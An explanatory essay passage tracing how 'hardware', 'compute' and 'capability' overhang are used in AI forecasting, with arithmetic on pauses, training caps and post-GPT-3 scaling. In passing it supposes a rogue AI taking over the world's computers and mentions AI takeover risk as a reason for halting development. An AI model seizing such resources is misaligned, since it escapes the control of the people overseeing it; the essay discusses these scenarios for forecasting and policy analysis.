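The spending meaning of "overhang" did not replace the hardware meaning, and both are now used alongside several others. Gwern, whose essay had helped make the case for bigger budgets, introduced another in a 2020 comment. He called it a "neural net overhang", and it revives the older idea that one powerful AI quickly becomes many.

Gwern argued that a neural network costs millions of times more to create than to run, so anyone with the hardware to train a human-level network can also run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts had reached much the same conclusion in 2018, but its argument depended on hardware accumulating before the software existed. Gwern's version doesn't require a missing insight, because the surplus comes from the way people train neural networks and exists as soon as training ends.

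Its size follows from the arithmetic of training, which takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model does. If the machines are equally efficient at both jobs:

**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second for each copy)**

The number of parameters cancels out, so a bigger model doesn't by itself mean fewer copies. The number of copies depends on how much text the model learned from and how fast the developer trained it. The cluster imagined earlier, which trained GPT-3 in a month, could run about 35,000 copies. A cluster that took a year to train GPT-3 would be a twelfth of the size and could run only about 2,900.

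This version also avoids a problem with the older one, in which most of the computers belong to banks and shops that are using them. Here the developer already controls the machines. Each new training run also creates another surplus, while Bostrom's surpluses could be used only once. But the copies are only as good as the model the developer has just trained, so a neural net overhang doesn't imply a large step in ability from one model to the next.

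Someone replied that the high cost of training sounded reassuring, since an AI couldn't quickly retrain itself. Gwern answered that it wouldn't have to retrain from scratch. GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, and developers can adapt a trained network to related work for a fraction of the original cost. They can also train a smaller network, sometimes a hundredth of the size, to imitate it. Most of these methods give similar abilities for less money, so they are better evidence for rapid copying than for a sudden rise in intelligence.

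Gwern later called the surplus that GPT-3 had used up a "small-scale industrial CS R&D budget hardware overhang" and warned against confusing it with other overhangs, such as the world's stock of computers that a rogue AI might take over. So even Gwern treated the spending version as one of many kinds of hardware overhang.

### What people meant by it in 2023

In March 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman reported in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that some friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" means. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that the older meaning was still common almost three years after GPT-3.

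Stein-Perlman didn't think this meaning was useful. With arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so whether enough hardware exists depends on which methods they have. The world's total supply is also the wrong thing to measure, because forecasts depend on how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use. Stein-Perlman therefore preferred to define an overhang by how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs, a definition that fits Jones's argument well. But Stein-Perlman thought people would probably do even better to avoid the term or define it every time.

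One respondent defended a more precise version of the older idea, that researchers might be only a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI with far less computing than the largest training runs to date. The respondent conceded that this is fuzzy, because even someone who knew every possible design couldn't tell how long people would take to find the right one.

This answers most of Stein-Perlman's objection, because it replaces perfect methods with methods that people have a realistic chance of finding. If such insights exist, a small group could overtake the largest labs, and watching those labs' budgets would give little warning. But nobody can measure this kind of overhang, while budgets and chip sales give at least a rough estimate of how much larger a training run could be.

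Another commenter listed seven things they used the term for. Several are possible effects of an overhang, such as "a couple hackers in a garage" making a breakthrough, or small labs making progress that outsiders can't see. One is how much easy progress researchers have overlooked, and another is what would happen if AI became the most profitable use of computing. The list also includes the difference between the computing needed to build an AI and to run it, which is Gwern's neural net overhang. Two people could easily agree that there is a "compute overhang" but mean different items on this list.

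In another 2023 discussion, a commenter pointed out that "hardware overhang" dates from a time when nobody knew whether the computing power or the method for human-level AI would come first. The reply was that ideas and training compute can substitute for each other well enough that asking which comes first isn't useful. Davidson's framework makes a similar assumption, under which a hardware overhang is a matter of degree.

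### Before and after human-level AI

Another reply to Stein-Perlman traced part of the confusion to the word "takeoff". Bostrom had described takeoff as happening after people build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), while in Paul Christiano's view, a slow takeoff starts earlier. The reply suggested separating overhangs in the same way.

A pre-AGI overhang exists to the extent that researchers could find a method good enough for AGI before they have made training runs as large as they quickly could. This might already be true for either of two reasons:

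- Current methods, with some obvious changes, would be enough, and scaling them up would take less effort than the Manhattan Project.
- Current methods are not enough, but researchers have a realistic chance of finding insights that would make them so.

These two cases are almost exactly the spending and hardware versions. Jones's argument comes closest to the first, while the late and sudden arrival that Shulman and Sandberg describe belongs to the second. Both cases happen before AGI, so the date of the jump can't always separate the two meanings.

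A post-AGI overhang is the extra intelligence that the first AGI could get from the same amount of training compute by improving its algorithms. The reply's author first described it as a gap between two amounts of compute, then corrected this when someone asked what the second amount was. Forethought's software intelligence explosion is the clearest example, and much of Bostrom's account of takeoff also fits this definition.

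The many copies that AI Impacts and Gwern described don't fit well in either group. They appear once the AI exists, but running them takes neither a larger training run nor a better algorithm. The copies could do the research that finds a better algorithm, so an overhang of copies might help use up a post-AGI overhang.

### An old definition with a new reason

The pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) went back to the AI Impacts definition in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, calling it the original use. The post estimates how many copies of an AGI could run as soon as somebody had trained it, using Meta's language model Llama 3 as a guide. Meta trained the version with 70 billion parameters on about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and devrandom estimated that one such chip could generate about 2,000 tokens a second. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second:

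24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

This is about 35 times the figure for GPT-3, mainly because Llama 3 was trained on 50 times as much text. The definition is from AI Impacts, but the surplus exists for the reason Gwern gave, which is that the developer needed the hardware for training. It didn't require a period in which chips got cheaper while people waited for an insight.

The estimate assumes that an AGI would have a similar ratio of training compute to running compute. In support of this, devrandom calculated that a person takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits of raw data in 20 years, and considered this comparable to the figure of about 2 × 10¹⁴ for Llama 3. This is weak support, because the figures differ by a factor of 30 and a bit of video isn't worth the same as a bit of text. If an AGI did need more training data, though, the developer would need more hardware to train it in the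 same time and could run even more copies afterwards.

devrandom also gave two reasons why the overhang might be smaller. A new method might need smaller training clusters, or a group of weaker models working together might reach AGI first. Each "AGI" would then be a whole team of models and take up much more of the hardware.

The comments were mostly about what a million copies could do. One reader pointed out that the world already has 8 billion people, so 1.2 million copies would add one for every 6,700. devrandom replied that people have a civilization to run, while the copies could all work on improving AI. The reader then asked why more people weren't already doing AI research if it was so valuable. A likely answer is that few people have the skills, whereas every copy of a good AI researcher would have them.

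Another advantage, according to devrandom, is that the copies are identical, so a developer could train one a little further and give the others the same improvement. A commenter objected that training a model for one task often makes it slightly worse at others, so a million specialists couldn't simply merge what they had learned. The objection weakens the idea of one giant mind made of copies, but the copies would still be a very large workforce.

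### Abilities that nobody is using

"Capability overhang" refers instead to a surplus in the finished model. The AI can already do things that people haven't got it to do, either because they don't know it can or because they haven't learned how.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase for GPT-4 in his newsletter *Import AI* in March 2023. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do when it was released. He expected people to discover its cleverest uses, and possibly new kinds of misuse, over the following months and years. In December 2025, he wrote of a "cyber-AI capability overhang" in *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025), after researchers had compared humans and AI systems at hacking into a realistic environment.

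A capability overhang of this kind could end faster than the older ones, because ending it requires no new chips or large training run. Somebody might publish a better way to prompt a model, or a program that lets it use tools, and anyone with access could copy it the same day. The size of the gain depends on how much the model can already do. In one online debate, a sceptic noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a programming benchmark with only a command line and 74% with a better set-up. That improvement is useful but modest, at least for programming, where developers had already worked hard to get the most out of their models.

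*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a December 2025 post, cites Jones's post but uses "overhang" differently. Jones meant a surplus of money for larger models, while the new post means a roughly tenfold improvement available to programmers who learn to use existing models well. Its main evidence is a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who felt he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, added that new colleagues sometimes used it best because they had no memory of older models' limits.

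Karpathy's tenfold figure is a feeling, not a measurement. He had been much less impressed in an interview published in October, before Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. The post itself suggests that this model caused much of the change of mind. If so, some of the supposed overhang was ordinary progress that people were still catching up with. A commenter also said that Claude Code planned a small feature incorrectly, then left out part of the corrected plan. More skilful users might have avoided this, but it could equally have been a limit of the model.

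In January 2026 OpenAI adopted the phrase and gave it a more commercial meaning. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. OpenAI found that among subscribers to the same paid version of ChatGPT, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working out an answer) as the median user. Among employees who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never tried its data analysis feature.

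The sevenfold figure shows that some people use ChatGPT much more heavily than others, but it is weak evidence of how much unused ability the model has. The heavy users may have harder problems, or they may be wasting tokens. OpenAI acknowledged that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. Descriptions of the figure also became grander as it spread. The report calls the tokens "thinking capabilities", and Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, referring to seven times the "amount of intelligence". Friar said that capability overhang had come up repeatedly at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos.

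Even within OpenAI, the meaning varied. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) describes an overhang between those who are taking advantage of AI tools and everybody else, which is a kind of inequality. If everyone used AI equally badly, Osborne's overhang would be zero, but the overhang would still be large under OpenAI's other definitions.

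The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that a product doesn't clearly meet a need. This is a reasonable suspicion of a company that sells AI, since an ability may go unused because few people want it. It applies less to Clark's version, which is about abilities that nobody has found yet.

The meaning of "compute overhang" has also kept changing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses it for everything that was ready for AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chip factories could switch to AI chips, huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. This use combines the two main meanings, because the factories and text already existed but companies still had to spend heavily to turn them into AI. According to the essay, the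 world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, with a doubling time of seven months. That doubling time would produce only about a 170-fold increase by May 2026, so growth must have been faster earlier or one of the figures is wrong.

By May, according to Second Thoughts, demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply, and the overhang might run out over the next few years. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described a widening overhang. Both could be right, because Second Thoughts was writing about chips running short, while OpenAI was writing about too few people making full use of ChatGPT.

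## Would slowing AI down create an overhang?

A legal limit on AI training could also create an overhang, in which the missing input is permission. Suppose a government stops developers from training larger models for some years, while chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. When the limit ends, developers could use the cheaper chips, the better methods and the money they would otherwise have spent, and AI might improve much more suddenly than without the limit. This surplus would combine the two main versions of overhang, hardware and spending.

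In February 2023 OpenAI used this reasoning to argue for building AGI early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. If AGI came early, takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and a slower takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems. This is close to Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that AI arrives more gently if it comes while hardware is still scarce. But the essay also says that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of training compute.

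One reader in the thread objected that companies could still spend far more on training, so an AGI built very soon would arrive with a large overhang. Another thought Altman had a ten-year delay in mind, after which computers would be so much better that an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader was describing a surplus of money and the second a surplus of hardware. Moving faster gives cheap hardware less time to build up, but AGI then arrives before developers have spent much of the money available.

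In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause could create a dangerous overhang. Most proposals for a pause, Belrose pointed out, left out chip research, which is hard to stop because chips have so many other uses. Belrose assumed that chip price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, which gives a 16-fold improvement after ten years and a 256-fold one after twenty. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of that improvement to build larger models. They would then have little time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour before the next improvement. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs like this, so even a moderate overhang could outweigh the benefits of a pause.

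### A five-year cap in numbers

Suppose a law holds the largest training run at its present size for five years, and price-performance doubles every two years:

2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7

When the cap ends, the same budget buys 5.7 times as much compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, the extra compute would cut a model's loss by only about 8%.

But budgets would probably have grown too. If spending on the largest run would have doubled every year without the cap, developers would have another 32-fold increase to catch up on.

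| What developers can use when the cap ends | Increase in the largest run | Source of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, with the old budget | 5.7-fold | Hardware |
| Larger budgets, at the old prices | 32-fold | Spending |
| Both | 181-fold | About one third hardware and two thirds spending, on a logarithmic scale |

Without the cap, the largest run would have reached the same size by growing about 2.8-fold a year. The cap therefore adds no compute in the long run, but it could squeeze five years of growth into the time it takes to prepare one training run. That might still be a year or two if developers had to build a new data centre. If they knew when the cap would end, they could build it in advance, or they could take over machines that had been running existing models.

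The spending part is larger but less certain. Budgets grow partly because each impressive new model makes investors more willing to fund the next, and a cap would mean fewer such models.

One far higher estimate comes from a commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, who calculated that a three-year pause would end in a 32,000-fold jump, with 64-fold from chips, 64-fold from algorithms and 8-fold from budgets. The chip figure assumes three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times better than the last at running models. If price-performance instead doubles every two years, chips contribute about 2.8-fold. For algorithms, Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of about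 23-fold in three years. With these two figures and the same budget growth, the total is about 500-fold.

Even that figure is too high for a cap that still allows smaller training runs. Developers could use better algorithms in those runs as soon as they found them, so most of the software gain would appear during the cap instead of building up until it ended. That leaves the growth from chips and budgets, which is about 23-fold (2.8 × 8). Software gains would build up in full only if the law banned all new training.

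How much a cap matters also depends on how much unused money there was to begin with. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) separates a "ramp-up" phase, when developers are still raising their budgets, from a "ramped up" phase, when the largest run already costs as much as anyone will pay. Suppose that limit is $100 billion. If the largest run already costs that much, there is no overhang without the cap, and after five years of the cap developers could make the run 5.7 times larger. But if the largest run costs $100 million, developers could already make it 1,000 times larger, and five years of the cap raise this to 5,700 times.

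Gloor concluded that arguments like OpenAI's work only if transformative AI needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up in spending. If it arrives earlier, moving faster now mostly brings it sooner, and takeoff could be fast either way. Training costs were still rising quickly in 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures, so the ramp-up was probably not over.

### Would progress return to its old path?

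Stein-Perlman wanted to define an overhang by how quickly developers could scale up. In *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts in September 2023, Stein-Perlman gave two conditions that must both hold for a rapid catch-up. The limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and progress must be able to return to roughly where it would have been.

The second condition may not hold. In the most worrying case, a five-year cap ends and developers make the whole 181-fold increase at once. In the mildest, they resume at the old rate, so the largest run grows 2.8-fold in the first year and AI stays five years behind where it would have been without the cap. Stein-Perlman thought the outcome would fall somewhere between the two but didn't know where. If a training run the size of GPT-4's would have produced a much worse model in 2018, then money and chips are not enough to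 catch up.

One reason to expect only a partial catch-up is that labs learn by training models. A run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the same lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. To catch up fully after the five-year cap, labs would have to skip more than two of these tenfold steps.

AI progress leads to further progress in other ways. Better models bring in money for the next model, attract talented staff, produce useful data and help researchers work faster. A cap would weaken all of these effects but not remove them, since existing models already bring in a lot of money.

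*Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this reasoning to hardware. If AI companies stop training larger models, they order fewer chips, and chipmakers have less reason to build factories or design better products, so the surplus expected to build up during a pause would be smaller. In the five-year example, if weaker demand stretched the doubling time for price-performance from two years to three, the gain from hardware would fall from 5.7-fold to 3.2-fold.

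The post cited the 2023 chip shortage as evidence for this. Chipmakers had been cautious about expanding even during a boom, so they would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers cut back. Commenters answered that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that companies would want more chips to run existing models, and that chipmakers can only build factories so fast anyway. One guessed that about 90% of the overhang would remain if the pause covered only the largest training runs.

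The effect on hardware depends heavily on which activities the law stops. AI now drives so much of the chip industry's growth that a halt to all AI development would probably slow hardware progress badly. A cap on the largest training runs would affect much less of the demand, since OpenAI and Anthropic use only a minority of the world's AI computing, and only part of that goes to training. But companies are building some data centres because they expect much better models, and they might cancel those under a cap. The argument that a slowdown would also reduce chip demand is therefore strong against the idea that a full halt would leave a huge surplus, but weaker for the kind of cap that governments are more likely to pass.

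### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts went through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Heninger looked for a case where an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend, but found no good example.

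The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and there was little more until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, especially jet engines built for aircraft. When a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, two years of very fast progress followed, but the record didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Even this case is a doubtful guide to AI, because record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in racing didn't slow the engines' development.

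A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that research is the bottleneck for many technologies, but AI's bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the historical record, but it assumes that chips would improve at the usual rate during the pause.

In the LessWrong comments on Heninger's post, another reader suggested the naval treaties that limited warships until 1936 as an example. By the reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the US Navy went from the equivalent of about 7 aircraft carriers at the start of the Second World War to 61 in 1945. Heninger found that the available data on navies were too unreliable to use. The size of a navy also depends mostly on the international situation, and the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty. The example does illustrate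 a danger, because the event that ends a limit may also make governments want to spend as much as possible.

### How the limit ends

A government can avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap gradually. In a reply under *AI pause will likely backfire*, another participant in the debate called Belrose's scenario a straw man, saying nobody was proposing to stop AI and then remove all limits at once. Heninger also thought a sudden end was unlikely. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with milder rules. In 1974, for example, scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines.

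Belrose answered part of this in advance, arguing that even under a gradual phase-out, the hardware that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the aim is to get back to the old path. If the five-year cap were followed by a five-year phase-out, the largest training run would have to grow eightfold a year to catch up with a path that is still rising, compared with 2.8-fold without a cap. But a government could instead raise the cap 2.8-fold a year, which would keep AI five years behind the old path and growth no faster than normal.

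This works only as long as the government keeps control. Stein-Perlman listed several ways to lose it, including a court ruling, an expiry date that nobody extends, and a "Sputnik moment" when a rival country appears to be ahead. Belrose expected that progress in countries outside the pause would create political pressure to end it quickly. Evading the cap also gets easier as training costs fall. At the rates in the example, a run that costs $100 million when the cap begins costs about $18 million when it ends, so many more groups could afford to break the law.

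In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky warned about a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves developers free to improve algorithms and build more hardware. He thought that after such a ban, progress could be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense. The ban might end because people came to feel that its supporters had "cried wolf", or because developers found a new way to scale up that the law didn't cover.

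### Would a cap push researchers towards better software?

If developers can't make their training runs larger, they might try harder to make them more efficient. Stein-Perlman doubted that this would make much difference. Staff who work on larger training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and the labs weren't short of money for algorithm research. If the labs could have made faster progress on software, they would presumably have done so already. Some improvements also work only at large scale.

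Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that important advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to more compute. If so, a cap on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress, although a cap on single training runs might still leave plenty of compute for smaller experiments.

Even the usual rate of software progress would be a problem for a long cap on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, as Carlsmith calculated. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expected progress to slow during a pause because there would be less compute for experiments, but noted that AI systems doing the research could speed it up again. A cap meant to hold capability steady would have to tighten as software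 improved. After five years at the usual rate, it would have to be less than 1% of its original size.

This suggests that ordinary software progress is more likely to gradually make a cap ineffective than to cause a jump when the cap ends. The exception would be a radically better method that could train a powerful AI within the legal limit. The cheap chips that had built up could then run that AI even with the cap in place. That would be a hardware overhang in the original sense.

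### Is a later jump worse than losing the delay?

An overhang could make a pause less useful without making it harmful. According to the May 2024 post, a pause reduces the valuable time near the end only if developers use up the surplus faster than they would have gone through the same stage without a pause. If the final climb to superintelligence would normally take two years, and using up the surplus also takes two years, the pause doesn't reduce that time. The post considers it unlikely that developers would use up a large overhang within months.

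A commenter in the thread about Altman's essay quoted Paul Christiano's simple way to compare early years with later ones. If faster progress takes away one year now but adds half a year later, it breaks even when a later year is worth twice as much. The same calculation works for a cap. Suppose a cap delays powerful AI by three years but makes the final approach a year shorter. People gain four early years and lose one late year, so the cap is worthwhile unless the late year is worth more than four early ones.

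Someone can take overhangs seriously and still want AI to slow down. Christiano thought safety research done close to a catastrophe would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the research so far, because the risks and the systems would be easier to study by then. But he also believed that faster AI progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

### Proposals since 2025

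Newer proposals would restrict more of the inputs that could build up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limiting the size of training runs, tracking AI chips and banning research that advances towards superintelligence. An earlier version (2025) describes a halt as the only acceptable response to the risk of an AI takeover.

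The research ban deals with the surplus of software that worried Karnofsky. It is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Tracking who has the chips wouldn't by itself stop them from getting cheaper. The agreement would therefore have to last until developers could build superintelligence safely, or end gradually. Scher and colleagues accept that new AI methods could make it less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

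Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the ways that restraint could backfire. Instead of one long pause, he prefers a series of checks in which developers would have to show that each new stage of AI was safe before starting it. This would reduce the risk of a single large jump, provided that developers could pass the checks often enough to keep a large surplus from building up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

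OpenAI's actions have been hard to reconcile with its 2023 argument. After Altman began raising money for chip manufacturing, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* accused the company of contradicting itself, since more chips would mean more hardware for a fast takeoff. A later update to the post said that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use aren't a surplus, but an AGI that arrived soon would still have far more hardware available than if nobody had built those chips.

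By September 2026 Pachocki gave a different reason to keep training smarter models quickly, saying people need them to defend against other AI systems. But Pachocki also thought no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

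## Have capability jumps since GPT-3 looked like either version?

Since GPT-3, there has been a long spending boom, which came later and more gradually than Jones expected, and at least one new method has acted like the end of a small hardware overhang. A hardware overhang would show up as a large gain from a new method on machines developers already had, and a spending overhang would show up as gains that track spending. Either kind of gain would have to come quickly to count as a jump.

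### Did budgets jump after GPT-3?

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase in compute takes almost three years, about twice the 18 months that Jones allowed. This growth was slower than in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, where the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. But it was much faster than in the lull between 2018 and 2021.

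The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3, and cost around $500 million. Jones had thought $500 million would buy a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's. It took five years for a company to spend that sum, and it bought about 16 times as much computing as Jones had assumed.

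The budgets behind these runs grew well beyond the $100 billion a year, including research spending, that Jones counted in 2020. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending alone that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

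A fairer comparison uses the capital investments of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three companies that Jones counted. In 2020 they were investing about $60 billion a year, 12,000 times the cost of GPT-3's computing. They plan to invest $595 billion in 2026, about 1,200 times the cost of Grok 4. By this measure the spending overhang has shrunk by a factor of ten but is still very large. The measure overstates the overhang, though, because most of the new data centres will run models for customers or do other work, and no company could use all of them for one training run.

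The fastest growth came in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year then, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, so nearly all of the 2023 surge came from buyers spending more. This looks quite like the burst and slowdown that the spending version predicts, but the surge followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, almost three years after GPT-3. GPT-3 seems to have convinced a few specialists as a research result, but most of the spending came only after there was a popular product.

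Since then, the companies that train the best models have kept growing faster than the chip supply. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Willingness to pay did rise enormously, then, but over several years, as in the gradual cases worked out earlier.

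### GPT-4.5

Larger budgets would also have to buy better models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a useful test because OpenAI made it mostly by scaling up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, training took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 400 to 1,800 times as many as GPT-3, or about the size of Jones's thousandfold case.

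Many people were disappointed with GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Sam Altman said the company was "out of GPUs" and struggling to meet demand.

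The disappointment doesn't show that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and under the 2020 scaling law a tenfold increase cuts the loss by only 11%. It would also have looked more impressive next to the original GPT-4, but people were comparing it with versions that OpenAI had been improving for two years, and with models from rivals that had better training methods.

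Still, this was a large increase in spending for a fairly small gain in useful ability. It also wasn't the only time the biggest budget failed to produce the best model. According to a note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used much more than that but didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs.

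### Reasoning models

A new method explains much of what happened instead. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict large amounts of text, as GPT-3 did. In post-training, developers make it more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. According to Epoch AI, most models until 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

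OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. During post-training, a reasoning model writes out its working on problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The finished model also writes out its working before it answers a user.

Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result. The saving varies from test to test, and Epoch AI had limited data for the estimate.

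The gains on some tests were very large. OpenAI's graphs for o1 and its successor o3 show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rising from about 26% to 88% as this kind of training grew 10,000-fold. Developers could not normally afford a 10,000-fold increase, but their spending on post-training started so low that they could multiply it many times before it made much difference to the total bill.

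GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming, even though OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train it. Each earlier generation of GPT had been trained with about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

This is the best match so far for the hardware version. The developers were using all their machines, as with Deep Blue, but for a kind of training that gave less improvement per dollar. They lacked a better method.

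However, a tenfold saving is a far smaller surplus than the thousandfold one in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example, and developers needed months to use it. Scaling up post-training took many experiments, which are slow and expensive on big models, and a supply of good problems for the models to practise on. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was under pressure from competitors and couldn't do all of this in time with a model the size of GPT-4.5.

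Reasoning models also write much more text for each answer, so running them takes more compute, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. A given set of machines can therefore run fewer copies, and many of the older texts described the ability to run many copies as the main danger.

A defender of the spending version could point out that the final training run is only part of the cost. OpenAI's computing bill for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. The method and the research budget changed in the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the gain each caused.

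The method also created a small spending overhang. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling it would cost almost as much as tripling all training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore didn't expect the cheap growth to last much more than a year, and expected the next GPT to need a bigger training run again.

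### Methods that work better at scale

The hardware and spending versions are harder to separate if a new method helps more when the budget is larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, over the LSTM, an older design for processing language, grows with the budget.

The experiment trained LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ operations, and fitted a curve to the best results for each type. The curves show how much compute each design needs to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder threshold of 2.5.

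Not all software progress works this way. Replacing an older optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training) with a newer one called Adam gave about the same saving at every size, as did the changes that separate a modern transformer from an early one. The experiments were also very small by current standards (GPT-3 used about 30 million times more compute than the smallest), so the same curves may not describe today's largest models.

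If the result holds, the three factors in the formula for effective compute aren't independent. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 for a small lab and 29 for a lab with 1,000 times the budget (the pairing is invented). Going from the small budget to the large one then raises effective compute about 3,600-fold (1,000 × 29 ÷ 8). An observer could correctly credit the extra factor of 3.6 to either software or spending, because the lab needed both to get it.

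This makes one of the older fears less likely to come true. A small group that found a brilliant method would get only its small-scale benefit, while a rich company that copied the method would gain far more. But tests on small models would underestimate such a method, so its first full-size use could be a surprise. Gwern's account of why other labs dismissed GPT-3's approach is roughly compatible with this, since the method's advantages were easy to miss until somebody paid for a large model.

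### The return of larger models in 2026

Companies kept building data centres while the final training runs of the best models grew slowly. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that this left more computing available relative to the size of each run, and that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance". Epoch AI didn't use the word "overhang", but it was describing one. The new methods had given labs a cheaper way to improve, so unused room for larger runs built up.

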